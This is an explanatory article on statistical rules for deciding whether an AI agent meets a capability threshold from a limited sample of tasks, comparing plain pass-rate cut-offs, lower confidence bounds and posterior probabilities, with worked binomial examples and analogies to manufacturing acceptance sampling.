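# Lower confidence bound and probability rules for certifying a system's capability from a finite sample

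## Deciding pass or fail from a limited number of tests

An acceptance rule is a procedure for deciding, from a limited number of tests, whether a system performs well enough for its purpose. Manufacturers have used such rules widely since the Second World War in what is called acceptance sampling. An inspector draws some items from a production lot, counts the defective ones, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on that count. Inspecting every item would cost too much or take too long, and some tests destroy the item. Software engineers face the same problem when they certify a program's reliability, as do evaluators of artificial intelligence, who have to judge from a few dozen or a few hundred tasks whether an AI system can do a kind of work dependably. Practice in AI is much less settled than in manufacturing. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,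 from the US standards agency NIST, consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge" in January 2026.

As a running example, suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, must succeed on at least 90% of tasks of a certain kind. The evaluator tests it on 50 tasks drawn at random from all tasks of that kind and marks each one a success or a failure. The results are independent, meaning that the result on one task does not affect the result on another. An acceptance rule determines whether 45 successes, which is 90% of 50, are enough to pass or whether the evaluator should require more, such as 47 or 49.

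### True capability and measured score

The agent's true capability is its long-run success rate on the whole population of tasks. The evaluator cannot observe this rate directly and has only the measured score, which is the share of the 50 test tasks on which the agent succeeded.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guide for AI evaluation, makes the same distinction in different terms. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in a test as draws from an unseen "super-population". Certification is a claim about tasks the agent has not yet attempted, so it requires a confidence bound as well as a score. The measured score would be enough by itself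 if the evaluator cared only about these 50 tasks and the agent gave the same result on each of them every time.

The claim must also specify the system, including how much computation it may use. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on an agent's computation changes its measured capability, so the same agent with a small budget and with a large one counts as two systems with two true capabilities. True capability is an average over tasks, so a true capability of 90% does not mean that every task has a 90% chance of success. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, the evaluation organisation METR reports that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

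Because the 50 tasks are only a sample, the measured score will usually miss the true capability by some amount in one direction or the other. This is sampling error. The usual measure of its size is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured score over many repetitions of the test with fresh tasks. For a success rate it has a simple form. With true capability p and n independent tasks,

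standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At p = 0.9 and n = 50, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, or about two tasks out of 50. An agent whose true capability is exactly 90% will solve 45 tasks on average, but it will solve 48 or more in about one test out of nine and 42 or fewer in about one out of eight. An evaluator who sees 48 successes therefore cannot tell a lucky 90% agent from an ordinary 96% one. In practice p is unknown, so the evaluator uses the measured score instead, which works poorly in small samples when the score is close to 100%.

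Sampling errors for real agents are about as large as the formula predicts. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) used completed results from ten agent benchmarks to check how closely the score on a random fifth of the tasks matched each agent's full score. The typical error was 3.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, where a fifth is 100 of 500 software issues to repair, and 10.8 points on TAU-bench Airline, where a fifth is 10 of 50 tool-use dialogues.

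### Two wrong decisions and the curve that describes them

An error in a score matters only when someone acts on the score. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes a score, which is a measurement, from a conclusion about how two agents compare, which is a decision. Judging one system against a fixed threshold is also a decision, and it can go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance passes a system whose true capability is below the threshold, and a false rejection fails one whose true capability meets it. Huang's procedures also let the evaluator leave a comparison unresolved for lack of evidence. The rules considered here allow only acceptance or rejection, so a rejected system may have plainly failed or may just not have done enough yet to pass.

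How often a rule makes each mistake depends on the system's true capability, which is unknown. Quality engineers therefore calculate, for each possible value of the true capability, the chance that a system of that capability would pass. This chance is called the acceptance probability, and plotting it against true capability gives the rule's operating characteristic curve. In the standard version, which the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* sets out, a rule consists of two numbers, how many items to test and how many failures to allow.

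In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US defence testers, Truett (2013) works through the running example of 50 tests and a required success rate of 90%. The table gives points on the curves for three of his plans. Six of the twelve figures are his, and the other six come from the same binomial calculation.

| Failures allowed in 50 tests | True capability 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
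|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 3.4% | 28% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 11% | 54% | 92% |
| 6 | 10% | 77% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The probability of passing rises from left to right in each row because better systems pass more often. With perfect knowledge, the curve would be a step, with a probability of zero below 90% capability and one at or above it, but with fifty tests it rises gradually. Allowing fewer failures shifts the curve towards higher capability, which reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. The evaluator needs more tests to bring the curve closer to a step, since allowing fewer failures does not do this.

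In manufacturing, the two errors are called consumer's risk, the chance that the buyer accepts a bad lot, and producer's risk, the chance that the buyer rejects a good one. Buyer and maker normally agree on one quality level that should nearly always pass and a worse one that should nearly always fail, and accept that lots in between may go either way. If a lot with 90% good items should pass and one with 80% should fail, allowing six failures in a sample of 50 gives a producer's risk of 23% and a consumer's risk of 10%. Allowing seven changes these to 12% and 19%.

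The running example has a single threshold rather than two with a zone between them, and Truett thinks this is where defence testing goes wrong. At a single threshold, the risks of false acceptance and false rejection add up to one. Under the plan that allows two failures, an agent just below 90% and an agent exactly at 90% both pass about 11% of the time, so the risk of false acceptance is 11% and the risk of false rejection is 89%. No rule based on the score can avoid this, because the test cannot distinguish agents that are so close. Changing the rule can only lower one risk by raising the other. Truett's stronger objection is that good systems often fail. A supplier whose system has a true success rate of 95%, and so half the permitted failure rate, has only a 54% chance of passing, or 28% if the plan allows a single failure.

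### Three candidate rules

These are the rules that the evaluator might apply to the 50 results:

- The plain threshold rule accepts the agent if its measured score is at or above the threshold, here 45 successes or more.
- The lower confidence bound rule accepts the agent if a one-sided lower confidence bound on its true capability is at or above the threshold.
- The probability rule accepts the agent if the probability, given the data, that its true capability meets the threshold is at least a set level, such as 95%.

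A lower confidence bound is a cautious figure that the evaluator computes from the results, normally somewhat below the measured score. If the evaluator repeated the 50-task test many times with fresh tasks and computed a 95% bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would lie at or below the true capability. The 95% therefore describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If a single test gives a bound of 86%, the method doesn't give a probability that the agent's true capability is above 86%, because that capability is a fixed value.

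People often want to know the probability that this particular agent meets the threshold, and the posterior probability provides it. To calculate it, the evaluator must first write down a prior, a spread of belief over the possible values of true capability before any testing. Each success then shifts belief towards higher values, and each failure shifts it towards lower ones. The posterior probability that the agent meets a 90% threshold is the total belief at or above 90% after all 50 tasks. Evaluators who start from different priors can get different answers from the same 50 results, though the difference shrinks as results accumulate.

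Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for language-model tests, note that people commonly read a confidence interval as if it were a credible interval, its posterior counterpart. The mistake is understandable because the two intervals are often nearly the same when calculated from the same data.

### Why AI evaluators have so few tests

More tasks would shrink the sampling error, but evaluators of agents do without them mainly because of cost. An agent usually has to read files, run commands, check the results and try again, perhaps for hundreds of steps, and every step requires at least one paid call to a model. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects the prices of running three leading models once through several benchmarks, as of June 2026. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a set of long command-line tasks on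 which agents worked for an average of 89 minutes each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, gathers prices for the most expensive tests, including PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Cost of one pass by one agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
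| Commit0 | 54 | $64 to $674 | Shi and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | about $170 to $1,200 | Li and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 20 | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 7 | $140 to $840 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

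Fifty tasks is an ordinary size for an agent test. Asgari and colleagues studied ten benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each, and two of them have exactly 50.

A few hundred dollars is not much for a large laboratory, but the tasks also cost money to make. Li and colleagues generated 120 candidate tasks and kept 46. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts whose expert labels cost an estimated $2 million. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) adds that reference solutions become harder to collect and check as tasks get longer and more realistic. An evaluator who wants to certify one skill can use only the tasks that test it, and even a large benchmark may have few of those. FrontierMath has around 300 mathematics problems, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that these fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

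Repeating the same tasks shows how consistent the agent is on each one, but it does not make up for having too few tasks. If the sample lacks the kind of task on which the agent fails, no number of repeats will reveal that failure. Repeats are also expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything eight times would raise one leaderboard's bill from about $40,000 to $320,000.

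Much current research tries to reduce the number of tests needed. Asgari and colleagues picked 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks by category and came within 0.8 points of one agent's full score, for $47 instead of $225. Such savings depend on the decision being made. Huang replayed finished benchmarks to find how many tasks an evaluator needs to tell reliably which of two agents scored higher, while leaving at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. The evaluator needed 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, and 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

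METR's measurements show how limited the evidence becomes for the most capable AI agents. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR data covering 228 tasks, a large set for the field. METR runs each task six times and needs at least one to two weeks per model. Even so, the newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was this wide because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) describes the capabilities that bear on AI research as "getting harder to measure".

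A demanding success threshold requires more tasks and a smaller share of faulty ones. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98% and fall below the threshold.

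## The plain threshold rule and its errors near the threshold

The plain threshold rule does not account for sampling error, so in the running example an agent passes with 45 successes out of 50 and fails with 44. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each outcome.

| True capability | Chance of passing (45 or more out of 50) | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 5% (false acceptance) |
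| 85% | 22% | 22% (false acceptance) |
| 88% | 44% | 44% (false acceptance) |
| 90% | 62% | 38% (false rejection) |
| 92% | 79% | 21% (false rejection) |
| 95% | 96% | 4% (false rejection) |

The rule usually classifies clearly weak and clearly strong agents correctly, and most of its errors occur with agents within a few points of the threshold. An agent with a true capability of 88% fails a fifth more tasks than the requirement allows, yet it passes 44% of the time.

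An agent exactly at the threshold passes 62% of the time rather than half the time because a score of exactly 45 counts as a pass, and such an agent scores exactly 45 in 18% of tests. If the rule required 46, the agent would pass 43% of the time. With 50 tasks, the plain rule slightly favours the agent, since its effective boundary, the true capability at which it accepts half the time, is 88.7%. This effect comes from counting in whole tasks. In larger tests, the chance that an agent at the threshold passes gets closer to one half but never falls below it. It is 54% with 500 tasks and 51% with 5,000.

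### How manufacturers measure capability

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, derive the same one-half result for factory processes, which manufacturers routinely approve with the plain rule. The score in this case is an index called Cpk. Suppose that a machine cuts shafts whose diameter must lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and that the diameters follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

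Cpk = the smaller of (U − m)/(3s) and (m − L)/(3s).

Cpk is the distance from the mean to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page of the agency's statistics handbook, gives an example with limits of 8 and 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. The upper limit is nearer, at a distance of 4, so Cpk is 4/6, or 0.67. This is poor, since a process should reach at least 1.

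Manufacturers commonly set the threshold at 1.00, 1.33 or 1.67. At 1.33, the nearer limit is four standard deviations from the mean, and a process centered between its limits makes about 64 defective parts per million.

Nobody can observe m and s directly, so an engineer measures n parts, puts the sample mean and sample standard deviation into the formula, and approves the process if the result reaches the threshold. According to Jiang and Yang, n is typically between 20 and 50, but NIST recommends at least 100 for capability studies.

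### Why a borderline process passes half the time

Let C be the true Cpk, Ĉ the engineer's estimate and C₀ the threshold. To find how often Ĉ reaches C₀, we first need to know how far Ĉ tends to stray from C. Jiang and Yang calculate this with the delta method, which assumes that small errors in the inputs have proportional effects on the result. Suppose the upper limit is the nearer one, so that C = (U − m)/(3s).

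1. With n normally distributed measurements, the sample mean has a variance of s²/n and the sample standard deviation has a variance of about s²/(2n). The two errors are independent.
2. A small error in the mean changes C by −1/(3s) per unit of error. A small error in the standard deviation changes C by −(U − m)/(3s²) per unit, which equals −C/s.
3. Multiplying each variance by the square of its effect, and adding the two, gives the variance of Ĉ:

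(1/(3s))² × s²/n + (C/s)² × s²/(2n) = (1/9 + C²/2)/n.

The standard deviation of Ĉ is therefore about σ/√n, where

σ = √(1/9 + C²/2).

At a Cpk of 1.33, this formula gives σ = 0.998. Jiang and Yang print about 1.05, an arithmetic slip; their simulations give 1.00. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from estimating the process's spread, and the rest from estimating its mean. With 32 parts, the standard deviation of Ĉ is about 0.18, so a process whose true Cpk is 1.33 will often measure as low as 1.15 or as high as 1.51.

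In large samples Ĉ is approximately normal around C. The acceptance probability is then approximately

Φ( √n (C − C₀)/σ ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The expression in brackets is the number of standard errors by which the true capability exceeds the threshold. When C equals C₀ it is zero for every n, and Φ(0) is one half. Extra measurements make the errors in Ĉ smaller, but about half of them still fall on each side of the threshold.

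The argument works for any score whose error becomes normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows. For a success rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). For the 50-task test, the formula gives acceptance probabilities of 16%, 50% and 95% for agents with true capabilities of 85%, 90% and 95%. The exact probabilities are 22%, 62% and 96%. They differ mostly because the number of successes must be a whole number.

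Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, describe the one-half result as a consequence of standard theory. Hardly any system sits exactly at its threshold, and for any fixed capability away from the threshold, the chance of error falls to zero as tests accumulate. One might also argue that a system just below the threshold is almost as good as one just above it.

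The second point is weaker for small samples, because the uncertain region is wide. With 32 parts, the formula gives at least a 30% chance of a wrong decision for every process with a Cpk between about 1.24 and 1.42. A process at the bottom of that range produces about 100 parts per million beyond its nearer limit, compared with about 10 at the top, so the rule often fails to distinguish two processes whose defect rates differ by a factor of ten.

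### How many real decisions fall near the threshold

In Jiang and Yang's simulations with 32 parts, the chance of a wrong decision exceeds 30% when the true Cpk is within about 0.05 of the threshold. How much this matters in practice depends on how many processes are that close, so they examined 880 dimensions from a manufacturing dataset, each measured 32 times. At a threshold of 1.33, the plain rule accepted 396 and rejected 484. Only 40 had an estimated Cpk within 0.10 of the threshold. Another 60 were within 0.29, the distance at which the formula's chance of error drops to 5%.

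The true capability of these processes is unknown, so nobody can count the wrong decisions. Jiang and Yang used the bootstrap, a method that treats the sample as a stand-in for the whole process. For each dimension, they drew 32 values at random from its 32 measurements, allowing repeats, and checked whether the new Cpk reached 1.33, repeating this 5,000 times. The flip rate is the share of resamples with the less common verdict, so it ranges from zero, when all the verdicts are the same, to 50%.

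The median flip rate was zero, so the plain rule gave a stable answer for most dimensions. For 7.84% of the dimensions, the flip rate exceeded 20%, which made the rule quite likely to give a different answer on another sample. The rate exceeded 30% for 4.77%. Flips were most common near the threshold and became negligible beyond a distance of about 0.5.

A flip rate measures how consistent a decision is, and a consistent decision can still be wrong. If a process with a true Cpk of 1.30 measured 1.60, most resamples would also pass, even though accepting the process was a mistake. The low median also reflects how varied these processes were. Their estimates ran from −6.8 to 34.2, where a negative value means that the sample mean was outside the limits. Decisions would flip far more often if all the processes only just met the requirement. Jiang and Yang suggest that processes end up there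 because manufacturers balance yield against the risk of poor quality.

### The exception for a perfectly centred process

The one-half result does not hold for a process whose mean lies exactly midway between its two limits. Cpk uses the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, so when the process is centred, an error in the sample mean in either direction lowers the estimate. When the process is off-centre, errors in the sample mean raise the estimate as often as they lower it.

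Jiang and Yang exclude this case from their theorem without working out its limit, but the limit follows from the same two sources of error. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables that stand for the errors in the mean and in the spread. In large samples,

√n (Ĉ − C) ≈ −|Z₁|/3 + C·Z₂/√2.

A process exactly at the threshold passes when this quantity is at least zero, which happens when Z₂ is at least √2/(3C₀) times |Z₁|. Plotted as a point, the pair (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the chance of passing is the share of directions that satisfy the condition:

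1/2 − arctan( √2/(3C₀) )/π.

At a threshold of 1.33 this is about 0.39, so the plain rule is somewhat stricter with a centred process than with an off-centre one of the same Cpk, however many parts the engineer measures.

Both papers nevertheless run their main simulations on centred processes. In the second, Jiang and Yang set the mean at zero with limits of −4 and 4. They state that this satisfies the conditions for their variance formula, although the first paper rules this case out. The effect is visible in one of their tables, which gives the average cost of the plain rule's errors, with 32 parts and a stated Cpk of 1.33, for several ratios of the cost of a false acceptance to that of a false rejection. Dividing each average cost by its ratio gives the acceptance probability, which is about 0.40 in every row.

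The table counts these acceptances as errors. They would not be errors at exactly 1.33, so the simulated process was probably just below the threshold. The listed simulation settings include 1.32 but not 1.33. Direct calculation for 32 parts gives an acceptance probability of 0.40 at 1.32 and 0.42 at 1.33. The simulations still show how centred processes fare, but they do not test the theorem under the conditions it assumes.

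Jiang and Yang consider exact centring uncommon because tools wear and processes drift. In small samples, however, a slightly off-centre process passes about as often as a centred one. With 32 parts, this holds for offsets much smaller than 0.18 process standard deviations, which is the standard error of the sample mean.

The exception does not arise for an agent judged on one pass rate, because a success rate has no second limit. A similar effect occurs when an agent must clear several thresholds, since the verdict then depends on its weakest result. In a large test, an agent exactly at the threshold on each of two independent measures clears both only about a quarter of the time.

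### Pass-rate gates for AI systems

Several recent schemes for approving AI systems use the plain rule. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate for agents that work in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. A language model judges whether the agent's response to each test scenario passes. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved for deployment. One that passes at least 80% but less than 95% needs approval from an authorised person, and the system blocks any agent below 80%. The scheme requires more scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy, but the verdict depends only on whether the raw pass rate meets the cut-offs, regardless of how many scenarios were tested.

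The test suites in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot had 30 scenarios each, so an agent needed 29 passes to meet the 95% cut-off for approval. If the scenarios were independent draws from the agent's work, an agent with a true capability of 90% would be approved 18% of the time, and one at exactly 95% would be approved 55% of the time. An agent at 75%, which should be blocked, would reach the 80% cut-off 35% of the time. Human review in the middle band makes a false rejection at the 95% cut-off less harmful, since the agent can still be deployed, but it doesn't protect against wrongly approving an agent outright. Tuan and Sanyal describe both cut-offs as illustrative and not yet calibrated against real incidents, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%.

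A plain threshold rule can work well when the systems it judges are far from the threshold. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for new versions of a marketing assistant, tested on 59 to 133 scenarios. A version must meet five requirements, including at least 80% task success and at least 95% on safety tests. Earlier versions had succeeded on about 92% to 95% of tasks, and Maiorano set the 80% threshold well below that so that ordinary variation would not block a release.

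With 59 scenarios, a version with a true success rate of 92% would miss the 80% cut-off less than 1% of the time. This 12-point gap protects only against false rejection. A version whose true rate had fallen to 75% would still pass the task-success requirement about one time in six, and only the other four requirements could then reject it.

Some designers acknowledge the sampling problem but keep the rule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, compares pass rates on ordinary rules with a fixed threshold such as 95%, and calls the threshold "directional rather than precise" when there are few scenarios. This is fair, but it leaves open what a developer should do with an agent that scores 96% on 25 scenarios.

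Larger tests reduce errors near the threshold but don't eliminate them. China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that explains AI regulations. It also requires correct refusals on at least 95% of 300 questions that a service should decline. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample, a service with a true acceptable-answer rate of 88% would pass the first requirement only about 3% of the time, compared with 44% for the 50-task test. A service with a true rate of exactly 90% would still pass only about half the time.

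Other developers have begun to replace the raw pass rate. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) built a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Whether a new version may replace the old one depends on the estimated probability that it is worse by more than a set amount. In simulations where the new version was worse, a naive gate promoted it between 29.3% and 41.8% of the time, depending on the scenario, while the probability-based gate promoted it between 22.2% and 35.1% of the time.

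## The lower confidence bound rule

An agent whose true success rate equals the threshold passes the plain threshold rule about half the time, however large the test. The lower confidence bound rule compares the bound, rather than the score, with the threshold. This lets the evaluator decide in advance on a much smaller chance of passing such an agent, called the tolerated error α, which is usually 5%. In the running example, an α of 5% means the agent needs 49 successes out of 50 rather than 45.

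### The guarantee and its proof

Let p be the agent's true capability, p₀ the threshold and L the bound. L varies from one test to the next because it depends on which tasks the evaluator happens to draw. It is a lower confidence bound at level 1 − α if

P(L ≤ p) ≥ 1 − α for every possible value of p.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* to judge robots that learn by imitating people. The condition must hold for every p because the evaluator does not know the true value.

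The limit on false acceptance follows in two steps:

1. Suppose the agent is below the threshold, so p < p₀. The rule accepts it only if L ≥ p₀, and then L is also greater than p.
2. By the definition, L is greater than p with probability at most α, so the rule accepts the agent with probability at most α.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) proved the same result earlier for robots tested in simulation. There, a robot passes if an upper bound on its failure rate is within a limit. This is equivalent to requiring a minimum value for a lower bound on its success rate, because the two rates sum to one.

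The proof does not depend on how the agent works or how complicated its tasks are. It requires a bound that meets the definition, and the usual methods provide one only if the results are independent, the tasks all come from the same population, and the evaluator fixes the number of tasks beforehand. An evaluator who keeps testing until the score looks good enough loses the guarantee, as the 2024 paper warns.

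### The bound for 49 successes out of 50

The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934. For x successes, the bound is the true capability at which an agent would score x or better with probability α. At any lower capability, that probability would be less than α, the minimum the evaluator will tolerate.

With 49 successes out of 50, "49 or better" means either 50 successes or 49, so the bound is the value of p that solves

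p⁵⁰ + 50p⁴⁹(1 − p) = 0.05.

The solution is 0.909, which is above 0.90, so the agent passes. With 48 successes, the bound is 0.879 and the agent fails despite a measured score of 96%, because 48 successes in 50 tasks do not rule out a capability below 90%.

A perfect score on a short test can fail for the same reason. An agent exactly at the threshold solves n tasks in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29, so no score on a test of 28 or fewer tasks is high enough to pass.

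### The same rule as a hypothesis test

An evaluator can reach the same verdict with a hypothesis test instead of a bound. The null hypothesis is that the agent's true capability is no higher than the threshold, and the p-value is the chance that an agent exactly at the threshold would score at least as well as this one did. If the p-value is at most α, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis and accepts the agent.

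The p-value is 3.4% for 49 successes and 11.2% for 48, so this test also requires at least 49 successes. The two procedures always agree, because the exact bound is the lowest capability that the test would not reject. A bound at or above 90% means the test rejects every capability below 90%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that tests and intervals therefore have the same weaknesses, so an evaluator who distrusts an interval gains nothing by switching to the corresponding test.

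Because the bound does not depend on a particular threshold, readers can apply their own. A reader who requires only 85% can see that 48 successes, with a bound of 87.9%, are enough.

Evaluators often report a two-sided 95% interval, which normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An evaluator who compares the lower end with the threshold is therefore using an α of 2.5%, not 5%. In the running example, the lower end for 49 successes is 89.4%, which is below the threshold, so only a perfect score passes. An agent with a true capability of 98% would then pass 36% of the time, instead of 74% with an α of 5%. The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval gives an α of 5%.

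### How many accepted agents are bad

The guarantee limits the share of bad agents that the rule accepts. The share of accepted agents that are bad also depends on which agents are tested, so the guarantee does not limit it.

Suppose 1,000 agents take the 50-task test. The bad ones have a true capability just below the 90% threshold, and the good ones have a true capability of 95%. The rule accepts 3.4% of the bad agents and 28% of the good ones. If the groups are equal in size, it accepts about 17 bad agents and 140 good ones, so 11% of the accepted agents are bad. If 900 of the 1,000 are bad, it accepts about 30 bad agents and 28 good ones, so more than half of the accepted agents are bad. The rule keeps its guarantee in both cases because the guarantee only limits the chance that a bad agent is accepted.

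The share of accepted agents that are bad also depends on how bad the bad agents are. An agent with a true capability of 80% passes only about once in 5,000 tests. If the 900 bad agents were all at that level, fewer than 1% of the accepted agents would be bad. An evaluator therefore needs some estimate of the candidates' quality to calculate the chance that an accepted agent is good. The confidence bound does not use such an estimate.

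### Three ways to compute the bound

The simplest alternative to the exact method is the normal approximation, also called the Wald method. It calculates the standard error from the measured score, then subtracts 1.645 standard errors from that score. The multiplier is 1.645 because a standard normal variable exceeds that value in 5% of cases.

Wilson's method also uses 1.645 standard errors, but it calculates the standard error at the capability under test. At a true capability of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 points. The agent therefore needs to score at least 7.0 points above 90%, which is 48.5 successes, rounded up to 49.

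The table gives the 95% lower bound from each method. The last column is the chance that an agent exactly at the 90% threshold would do at least as well.

| Successes out of 50 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Chance at 90% capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 83.0% | 80.8% | 80.1% | 62% |
| 47 | 88.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 25% |
| 48 | 91.4% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 11.2% |
| 49 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 3.4% |
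| 50 | 100% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 0.5% |

The normal approximation accepts an agent with 48 successes, so its real false acceptance rate just below the threshold is 11.2%, more than twice the intended limit of 5%. A lucky score makes the estimate look more precise as well as higher. If an agent with a true success rate of 90% solves 48 tasks, its estimated standard error is 2.8 points instead of 4.2. After a perfect score, the standard error is zero and the bound is 100%, so an agent that solved every task in a three-task test would pass at any threshold.

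The stricter methods reject more good agents, as the next table shows.

| Rule | Successes needed | Passes at 90% | Passes at 95% | Passes at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | 45 | 62% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Normal approximation, α = 5% | 48 | 11.2% | 54% | 92% |
| Wilson or exact, α = 5% | 49 | 3.4% | 28% | 74% |
| Wilson or exact, α = 2.5% | 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 36% |

The effective boundary of the exact rule is 96.7%, compared with 88.7% for the plain rule. To be reasonably sure of passing a 90% requirement on 50 tasks under the exact rule, a developer needs an agent that fails about one task in 50, although the requirement itself allows one in ten.

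Part of this strictness arises because successes come in whole numbers. The evaluator wants a false acceptance rate of 5%, but requiring 49 successes gives 3.4% and requiring 48 gives 11.2%. Vincent and colleagues (2024) revive an old method that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing the bound. The evaluator would still accept every agent with 49 or 50 successes, and would also accept an agent with 48 if the random number exceeded 0.79. This raises the false acceptance rate at the threshold to exactly 5% and the chance that a 95% agent passes from 28% to 33%. No other valid bound underestimates the true capability by less on average.

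The method suits robotics, where researchers often run fewer than 50 trials. It is harder to defend as a certification rule, because its random step could give two agents with identical results different verdicts. Vincent and colleagues (2023) report that no method without this step can improve on the exact bound.

Wilson and the exact method require the same number of successes with 50 tasks, but not with 100. With 100 tasks and the same threshold, the normal approximation requires 94 successes, Wilson 95 and the exact method 96. Their false acceptance rates at the threshold are 11.7%, 5.8% and 2.4%. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 62% chance of passing under Wilson and a 44% chance under the exact method. The normal approximation improves slowly as tasks are added, and its false acceptance rate is still about 6% with 1,000 tasks.

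The choice between Wilson's method and the exact method depends on what the evaluator has promised. An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) compares an interval that reaches its stated coverage for every true rate with a shorter one that reaches it only on average. Only the exact method supports a certificate stating that the chance of false acceptance is at most 5%. If "about 5%" is acceptable, Wilson's method rejects fewer good agents.

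Some recent schemes use the strict version. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for control software that a buyer can run but not inspect, such as a program that adjusts the antennas of a mobile network. The test certifies the software only if the exact upper bound on its failure rate is within the buyer's limit. The paper rules out the normal approximation as unsafe when failure rates are close to zero.

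### Coverage experiments

The normal approximation causes trouble at more than one threshold. Brown, Cai and DasGupta showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001) that its coverage is erratic in far more cases than textbooks had suggested. For small samples, they recommended Wilson's method or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions). They ran this 80,000-test experiment five times. For each test, they computed intervals by several methods at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

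With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less often than stated. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level at every test size. The exact intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

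The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all true rates from 0 to 1, but an acceptance rule with a 90% threshold depends on coverage near 90%. With 50 tasks and a true capability of exactly 90%, direct calculation gives the two-sided 95% normal interval a coverage of 87.9%. The experiment also counts errors at both ends of the interval, whereas false acceptance comes only from a lower end that is too high.

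### What changes for a one-sided bound

A two-sided interval can have good coverage because too many errors at one end offset too few at the other. Liu and Kott's *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* gives this as the reason a good two-sided method may fail when the user needs only one end. The errors are uneven because the measured score is skewed. An agent whose true capability is 90% can score at most 10 points above it but much further below.

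In the running example, for an agent at exactly 90%, the normal approximation's two-sided 95% interval is too high in 11.2% of tests and too low in 0.9%, so nearly all of its errors are on the side that causes false acceptance. Wilson's interval is too high in 0.5% of tests and too low in 2.5%, so most of its errors are harmless.

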